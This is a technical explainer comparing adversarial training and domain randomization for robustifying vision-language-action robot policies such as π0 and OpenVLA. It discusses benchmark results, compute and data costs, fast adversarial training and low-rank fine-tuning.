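Each training step combines three losses with equal weight. The first is the ordinary loss on the undisturbed demonstration. For the second, the method applies one kind of input change and then searches for the worst additional pixel noise, using three gradient steps and an ε of 8. For the third, it searches for the worst small error in the demonstrated actions, again in three steps.

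To choose the kind of input change, the method gives each kind i a score and picks the highest:

$$r_i+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here r<sub>i</sub> is how much this kind has recently raised the loss, on a standardized scale, n is the number of training steps so far, and n<sub>i</sub> is how often the method has picked this kind. Suppose α is 1 and n is 100. If dead pixels have an r of 0.8 after 40 picks, their score is 1.14. If lighting has an r of only 0.1 but the method has picked it just four times, its score is 1.17, so lighting comes next. (The paper's pseudocode gives the reward the opposite sign, which would favour the mildest changes.)

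The table shows success rates with π0. "Random" means training on randomly chosen input changes. Guo and colleagues call this domain randomization, although it alters recorded demonstrations instead of rendering new scenes. BYOVLA paints over distracting parts of the image while the robot works, without changing the policy's weights. "Action search" is RobustVLA without any of its training on changed inputs.

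| Disturbance | π0 | Random | BYOVLA | Action search | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Gaussian image noise | 51.4% | 64.1% | 58.7% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 43.1% | 40.8% | 93.8% |
| Blur | 93.7% | 88.7% | 95.2% | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| Colour | 61.7% | 54.0% | 54.2% | 53.9% | 69.5% |
| Image rotation | 73.3% | 85.9% | 77.7% | 64.1% | 94.4% |
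| Image shift | 74.6% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 63.2% | 92.7% |
| Irrelevant objects | 93.1% | 80.8% | 93.7% | 91.2% | 94.2% |
| Lighting | 94.3% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6% | 61.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |

RobustVLA outperformed the original π0 under every disturbance and lost only half a point when there was none, so adversarial training does not always reduce ordinary performance as much as it did in Lechner's experiments. But RobustVLA gained only about one point with new lighting and about one with irrelevant objects, partly because π0 already succeeded in more than 93% of those trials.

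The "Action search" column comes closest to testing transfer, because this version trained on optimized errors but no changed images. Success with dead pixels nearly doubled, while success with altered colours, rotations and shifts fell by 8 to 11 points. Across the table's eight visual disturbances, it averaged 69.7%, against 70.4% for the original policy. Most of RobustVLA's visual robustness must therefore come from training on changed images.

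Results on OpenVLA fit the frequency account better. RobustVLA raised success by 60 points under Gaussian noise, 47 with dead pixels and 22 with blur. The gains were smaller with altered colours (7 points), rotations and shifts (about 4 each), and new lighting (0.5).

Random training did surprisingly badly, cutting success by 12 points when irrelevant objects were present. Guo and colleagues think the policy overfitted to a few easy disturbances. Varied scenes have usually helped in simulators, so this result is better evidence about one way of altering recorded images than about domain randomization in general. The test included rotations and shifts of existing images but no real changes of viewpoint, which Fei and colleagues found to be among the hardest changes for VLA policies.

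For non-visual disturbances, average success rose from 44.5% to 53.3% under action noise and from 80.9% to 88.5% with altered instructions. With one random input disturbance and one random action disturbance applied together, RobustVLA did 14.5 points better than π0.

Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned policies for four tasks on a real FR5 arm, with 25 demonstrations per task. Every policy succeeded in all undisturbed trials. They then added a neon light and irrelevant objects, disturbed the motors, altered the camera images digitally, and gave spoken instructions with dialect or irrelevant words. Over ten trials per task for each of these four types of disturbance, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points above π0's. On one task, increasing the number of demonstrations from 25 to 100 raised π0's success rate from 37.5% to 65.0% and RobustVLA's from 92.5% to 95.0%. Neither π0 nor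 BYOVLA, the two policies compared with RobustVLA, had trained on disturbed images, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of searching for bad cases from that of seeing varied ones.

### Random variation on the same policies

A later method, *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026), does not use the inner search. It trains policies on random disturbances that gradually become more severe, first in the instructions and then in the images, and finishes with undisturbed demonstrations. The table compares it with RobustVLA on the same two policies.

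| Disturbance | OpenVLA, RobustVLA | OpenVLA, STRONG-VLA | π0, RobustVLA | π0, STRONG-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 38.1% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 93.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 60.9% | 1.0% | 93.8% | 81.3% |
| Image rotation | 26.6% | 36.0% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Image shift | 47.3% | 51.8% | 92.7% | 93.0% |

Random variation did clearly better on colour and clearly worse on noise, as the frequency account predicts. The colour result should be read with some caution, though. The figures for RobustVLA and the original policies match those that Guo and colleagues published, so Xie and colleagues probably reused them. They say they matched the severity of the disturbances, but elsewhere in their paper the original π0 succeeds in 91.5% of trials with altered colours, not 61.7%. Severity evidently varied between their tests. If STRONG-VLA's colour test was milder, that would explain much of its lead.

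In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) searched for the most harmful colour, brightness, height and beam width of a spotlight. In one group of LIBERO tasks, the success rate of SmolVLA fell from 81.2% to 15.4% under random spotlights and to zero under the optimized one. After training with random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, the policy succeeded in 77.4% of trials under random spotlights and 78.8% under the optimized one. A spotlight has only a few adjustable settings, so random training could cover them far better than it could cover a patch. After retraining, the optimized spotlight did no more harm than random ones, which suggests that the search had targeted the original policy. A new search against the retrained policy might do more damage. Random variation can also teach a policy to ignore something it needs.

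The retrained policy had stopped using colour. On another group of tasks, it did as well with greyscale images (90.5%) as with colour ones (89.8%), while the original policy dropped from 89.4% with colour to 10.0% with greyscale. Watanabe and colleagues then had a real arm pick up either a red or a blue ball under normal light. The original policy succeeded in 78.8% of trials and the retrained one in 48.8%. The mug robot would have the same problem if a red mug stood next to the blue one.

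The remedy was to vary everything except hue, which raised success to 95.0% under normal light and to 88.8% under the spotlight, where the original policy had succeeded 21.3% of the time. π0.5 often picked the wrong colour even before retraining, and the same change raised its success under normal light only from 47.5% to 51.3%. Watanabe and colleagues call the method adversarial training and write it as a min-max problem, but they replace the inner search with uniform random sampling, so their results are evidence about random variation.

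### Combining randomized scenes with a search

Engineers don't have to choose one method. They can render a random scene and then search for the worst perturbation of its image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\Big[L(\theta,x_\xi,y_\xi)+\lambda\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x_\xi+\delta,y_\xi)\Big]$$

The first term trains the model on random scenes, the second trains it on attacks within those scenes, and λ sets the balance between them. RobustVLA has roughly this form but uses edited images instead of rendered scenes.

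On the eight visual disturbances, RobustVLA's training on changed inputs raised π0's average success rate from 70.4% to 88.3%, while its action search alone slightly lowered it. Together they reached 91.2%, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects would predict. Without the rule that chooses the kinds of change by their effect on the loss, the average was only 79.6%. However, these figures don't separate the effect of the varied images from that of the pixel search, because RobustVLA's training on changed inputs always included both.

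Combining methods can also work no better than using one alone. *HyperSim* (2026) describes a test in which a person suddenly disturbed the target object while a real robot was working. Adding simulated demonstrations with adversarial disturbances raised success from 25% to 60%. A version that also used 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs realistic scenes from photographs, reached 60% as well. The more realistic images probably added little because the difficulty in this test was a moving object.

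The order of training may matter less for vision than Xie and colleagues suggest. They argue that a policy should train on undisturbed and disturbed inputs in separate stages because the two pull the weights in conflicting directions. With OpenVLA, success under familiar visual disturbances was 47.0% before training, 51.1% after mixed training and 51.3% after staged training. Under unfamiliar disturbances, the corresponding rates were 68.6%, 67.4% and 68.6%. They also found that the gradients from undisturbed and visually disturbed inputs pointed in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.51; conflicting gradients would have a negative value. The final stage on undisturbed data did help, since both scores fell below those of the original policy without it.

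The kinds of change the adversarial search covers seem to matter more. *Keep on Going* (2025) trained humanoid robots' movement policies with either random or adversarial disturbances of the same types and limits. The adversarially trained policies did better under random disturbances too. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) reports that robustness to disturbed actions depends closely on the conditions used during fine-tuning. Neither result concerns camera images, but both suggest that an engineer who wants the mug robot to keep working when a lamp is moved should include the lamp's position in the search.

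## What each approach costs in data and compute

Engineers have to render extra scenes to include a lamp's position in an adversarial search, and run the model extra times to search over pixels. Domain randomization requires neither, so it takes the least compute per training example. How much compute it saves depends on the simulator, the model and the length of the search.

### One training example

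Let g be the compute needed for an ordinary training pass. The forward pass computes the model's output and loss, and the backward pass computes the gradient for the weight update. Let f be the compute needed for a forward pass alone and r the compute needed to render a scene. Adversarial training adds K attack steps. A simple search over scenes renders m candidates, runs the model on each and trains on the one with the highest loss.

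| Method | Cost per example | Cost if r = 0.5, g = 1, f = 1/3, K = 10, m = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | r + g | 1.5 |
| Adversarial training | r + (K + 1)g | 11.5 |
| Search over scenes | m(r + f) + g | about 7.7 |

The figure for adversarial training is a little too high, because an attack step takes less compute than a training pass. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes. Half of that compute carries the gradient back through the layers to the image, and the other half computes the gradient for the weights. An attack step needs a forward pass and only the first half of the backward pass, so it takes the equivalent of two forward passes, while a training pass takes three. Ten attack steps and a weight update then take the equivalent of 23 forward passes, or about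 7.7g, and rendering brings the total to about 8.2g. The training method in that study takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes per image because its loss also compares the model's outputs with and without the attack.

With this correction, searching eight scenes takes more compute than ten attack steps once r exceeds about 0.57. r could easily be higher than that for a small detector trained with a realistic renderer, but it is probably much lower for a policy with billions of weights and a simple renderer.

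Engineers can also render each image once and train on it many times. If the model sees every image ten times, the compute per example for domain randomization falls from 1.5 to 1.05. Adversarial training saves the same 0.45, but this matters much less because engineers must rerun the attack whenever the weights change.

The model leaves out the number of examples each method needs, the time spent on a real robot and the work of building a simulator. It also assumes that a single forward pass is enough to measure how hard a scene is, but finding out whether a VLA policy fails at a task takes a complete run. When Watanabe and colleagues searched for the most harmful spotlight, they tried 300 settings on five tasks each, which took 4 to 14 hours on one GPU. Training the policy took 114 hours on the same type of GPU. One such search is practical, but nobody could repeat it before each of the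 200,000 weight updates.

### Measured costs, from the robot hand to VLA policies

OpenAI's robot hand gave domain randomization a reputation for needing a lot of compute. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports that the policy trained for several months on 64 V100 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, gathering about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Very little of this compute went to images. The policy received the cube's position and orientation as numbers, which a separate vision model learned to estimate from three cameras. For the simpler task of turning a block, a vision model trained for 2.5 hours had an orientation error of 7.0 degrees on real images, and one trained for 12.8 hours had an error of 5.1 degrees. The policy that moved the fingers trained for almost 14 days, even at a quarter of the usual scale. Rendering still needed its own machines,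 each with one V100, and the engineers added more until rendering no longer slowed training.

Developers of VLA policies usually start from a pretrained model, which makes training much shorter. The table gives training times from Watanabe and colleagues, *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026), *GIFT* (2026) and *FASTER* (2026). None of these runs included an inner search.

| Policy and training | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours | Source |
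|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 200,000 updates | 1 RTX A5000 | 114 hours | 114 | Watanabe and colleagues |
| miniVLA, 15,000 updates | 2 L40S | 1–2 days | 48–96 | *Lost in Reconstruction* |
| OpenVLA, one pass through LIBERO | 4 L20 | 9.6 hours | 38 | *GIFT* |
| OpenVLA, one pass through BridgeData V2 | 4 L20 | 24 hours | 96 | *GIFT* |
| π0.5, 100,000 updates | 1 RTX Pro 6000 | 42 hours | 42 | Watanabe and colleagues |
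| π0.5 | 8 A800 | 1–2 days | 192–384 | *FASTER* |

GPU-hours are only a rough measure, because GPU speeds and training settings vary. The two π0.5 runs differ by at least a factor of four. Counting a single run also understates the compute that research takes. The project behind *Lost in Reconstruction* used about 1,500 GPU-hours, including failed runs.

If training time grows in proportion to the number of passes, ten attack steps per update would raise the 192–384 GPU-hours for π0.5 to about 1,500–2,900. Three steps, the number Guo and colleagues used for RobustVLA, would raise them to about 580–1,150. Watanabe and colleagues considered an exact inner search too computationally demanding for VLA policies, whereas their random image changes added no significant training time.

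Training also uses many images. In *Generative Control as Optimization* (2026), fine-tuning π0 on one RoboTwin task took 30,000 updates with 32 examples each. With three cameras, that makes about 2.9 million images, though many were presumably repeats. Engineers can reuse demonstrations this way, so they don't have to render new images for every update.

A policy that learns by trial and error needs new images at every step, because its actions determine what the camera sees next. In *ROAD-VLA* (2026), 850,000 simulated steps took 25.4 hours on one H100 with a standard reinforcement-learning method. *ShieldVLA* (2026) lists 4 to 700 GPU-hours per environment, for 2 to 25 million steps.

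An adversary lengthens training by a smaller proportion when the rest of training is slow. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two vision-language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and adding an adversary lengthened training by only about 25%. This adversary changed the model's internal representation of the input instead of its pixels, so the figure may not apply to a search for adversarial patches.

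### How many examples robustness needs

Adversarial training may also need more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple problem with two classes. Each example x consists of d numbers and has a label y, which is +1 or −1:

$$x = y\,\theta^{*} + \sigma z$$

Here θ* is a fixed vector of length √d, z is standard Gaussian noise, and σ is a small constant c times d<sup>1/4</sup>. A learner can multiply each of n examples by its label and average the results to get a weight vector w. It then classifies new examples by the sign of w · x. With high probability, a single training example is enough for an error of at most 1%.

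A rough calculation shows why robustness takes more. The correct class contributes about d to the score. As with any linear model, an attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When n is small, w is mostly noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate, so this sum is about 0.8dσ/√n. The attacker's shift stays below d only if

$$n \;>\; 0.64\,\varepsilon^{2}\sigma^{2} \;=\; 0.64\,c^{2}\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}$$

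More examples help because the noise in w averages out, leaving the attacker less to exploit. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough when ε is below a small constant. They also proved that any learning algorithm needs at least a constant times ε²√d/log d examples. Below that limit, the error under attack is close to 50%, no better than giving every example the same label.

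A 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image. If robot images followed this model, training on the larger images would require about seven times as many examples for the same ε. The proof uses only one fixed perturbation per class, so the extra data is necessary even if the attacker never adapts to the trained model.

Real images aren't Gaussian, and for some other kinds of data, robustness doesn't require extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples made up of only +1s and −1s. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounded every input to +1 or −1 needed no more than it did for ordinary accuracy. Images of handwritten digits are similar because most of their pixels are nearly black or white.

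On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its training images even under attack. It classified about 87% of new images correctly without an attack, but only 47% under attack.

With the corrected figures above, adversarial training takes about 5.4 times as much compute per example as domain randomization. A simulator can supply more images, but training on them takes more compute. If adversarial training also needed three times as many examples, it would take about 16 times as much compute overall.

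The 2024 study of scaling limits shows how far more data can go. Its best model trained on about 500 million images and had 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 71.07% for the earlier model trained with 50 million synthetic images. The researchers fitted the loss with a formula that, for ideal synthetic images, becomes

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

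N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The fitted values imply that with 100 times the compute, the model should be about 9 times as large and the dataset about 11 times as large. For the poorest synthetic images, a different fit implied that extra compute should go more toward larger models than toward more images.

The formula also predicts that matching human accuracy under these attacks would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. These estimates are for pixel-bounded attacks on tiny photographs, so the exact numbers don't apply to patches on a robot's table.

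Larger models may be more robust even without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that attacks succeeded about 13 percentage points less often for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. But that figure averages over random perturbations, masks and natural style changes, so it is weak evidence about optimized patches.

### Shortening the inner search

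Standard adversarial training computes one gradient to change the pixels and another to change the weights. "Free" adversarial training gets both from the same backward pass. As *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) explains, it replays each batch of images and updates the perturbation and the weights together:

1. Add the current perturbation to the batch and run one forward and one backward pass.
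2. Change the pixels to raise the loss and the weights to lower it.
3. Repeat on the same batch a few times, then keep the perturbation as the starting point for the next batch.

Four replays take r + 4g of compute, or 4.5 in the earlier example, and produce four weight updates. With a quarter as many passes through the dataset, total compute is close to that of ordinary training. However, each perturbation is slightly out of date because the weights change at the same time as the pixels.

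"Fast" adversarial training takes a single large attack step from a random starting point. With K = 1, each example needs 2.5 units of compute in the simple model, less than a quarter of the compute needed with ten steps.

The drawback of single-step training is the risk of catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse described earlier. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains that the model learns to produce misleading gradients, so the single step no longer finds a harmful perturbation. In one CIFAR-10 run in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under the one-step attack jumped around the 13th pass through the data, just as accuracy under a ten-step attack collapsed, so an engineer watching only the training loss would have thought the model was improving.

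*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* found the same failure even in a network with one convolutional layer, where a single filter could bend the loss surface enough to cause it. The paper's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes changes in the gradient's direction within the perturbation set, which keeps a single attack step informative. According to *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), however, some remedies take so much computation that training is as slow as with several attack steps. Checking for a collapse and stopping in time takes far less computation. In *Fast is better than free*, a five-step attack on one batch after each pass through the data was a sufficient check.

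Keeping the same patch from one update to the next reduces the computation needed for adversarial training with patches. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that making one patch for OpenVLA with the method of Wang and colleagues took about 15 hours on an H100. An attacker needs to do this only once, but a defender can't repeat it at every training update. Xu and colleagues therefore took only one patch step per update, over 50,000 updates with 16 images each. They also saved computation by training only the vision encoder.

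Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this work for new tasks by reusing encoder changes from two other tasks. On the Goal and Long tasks, average success under the old patches was 87.4% with this method, compared with 90.7% after 50,000 defence updates on each target task. Under newly optimized patches, the averages were 63.9% with reuse and 64.6% with the updates. Protecting ten tasks would take 100,000 defence updates instead of 500,000. The policies have to share an architecture and start from the same weights. The size of the changes also matters, because adding both at full strength reduced success on undisturbed Goal tasks from 97.2% to 86.4%.

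The attention-based defence of Zhang and colleagues used the same amount of data as that of Xu and colleagues but did far better against the attack on attention, so the size of the budget doesn't determine how well a defence works.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Training all of OpenVLA's roughly 7 billion weights takes about 112 GB of memory in a common setup, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. Each weight needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages kept by the optimizer. The intermediate results of each pass need additional memory.

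Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each large matrix W:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so together they contain about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many as W. If the same share holds for the whole model, the frozen weights take 14 GB, and the trained weights and everything needed to train them take about 2 GB. Engineers can add BA to W after training, so the extra matrices don't slow the finished policy.

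The saving in compute is smaller. Training still has to backpropagate through the frozen layers, but it can skip most of the weight gradients. By the earlier count, this reduces the compute for a training pass from that of three forward passes to about two. Attack steps don't use weight gradients, so their compute is unchanged.

| Fine-tuning | Ordinary training | With ten attack steps |
|---|---|---|
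| All weights | 3 forward passes | 23 forward passes |
| Low-rank | about 2 | about 22 |

Low-rank fine-tuning cuts compute by about a third in ordinary training but by only about 4% in ten-step adversarial training. Its main benefit for adversarial training is that a large policy fits on fewer GPUs.

Freezing a whole component has a similar limit. Watanabe and colleagues froze SmolVLA's vision encoder, so their weight updates didn't need a gradient through it. A pixel attack on the same policy would need that gradient to reach the image, and would also require storing the encoder's intermediate results.

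A restricted update may also provide less robustness. Zhang and colleagues transferred the changes to only 26 of the encoder's 51 groups of changed weights, scaled up to the same overall size. Average success under the old patches was 80.0%, compared with 87.4% when they transferred all the changes. They limited which weights could change, not the rank of the change, so this is only indirect evidence about low-rank fine-tuning.

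### Data from a real robot

Collecting data on a real robot means recording it instead of rendering it, which mainly takes a person's time. Watanabe and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for a task that didn't depend on colour and 240 for one that did. If each took a minute, including putting the objects back, the larger set would take four hours. Training takes longer but can run unattended.

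Engineers can't change the lighting in a recorded demonstration exactly. Moving a lamp to the other side of a mug, for example, would change the shadows and highlights, and the recorded image doesn't contain enough information to calculate them exactly. Engineers can record the task again under new lighting or use a generative model to approximate the new lighting. A new viewpoint requires another camera or another recording.

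Recorded images are still easy to alter, and changing only their brightness or contrast leaves the correct actions the same. An inner search works on them exactly as it does on rendered images, because it needs only the image, the correct action and the model's weights. Pasting in an optimized patch works too, as long as the patch doesn't cover the mug. Adversarial training can therefore be easier to set up when engineers have real demonstrations but no simulator, even though it takes more compute.

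Extra compute can sometimes replace extra demonstrations. Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA policy, trained with an inner search and varied images, did better on one disturbed task with 25 demonstrations than π0 did with 100. If each demonstration takes a minute to record, the 75 extra ones would take 75 minutes per task.

Testing on real hardware is slow for every method, and searching for hard scenes there would be even slower. Watanabe and colleagues allowed up to 15 seconds per run, so trying 300 spotlights once on each of five tasks could take more than six hours of robot motion, plus the time to reset the objects. They ran the search in simulation and tested only a few of the resulting spotlights on the real arm.
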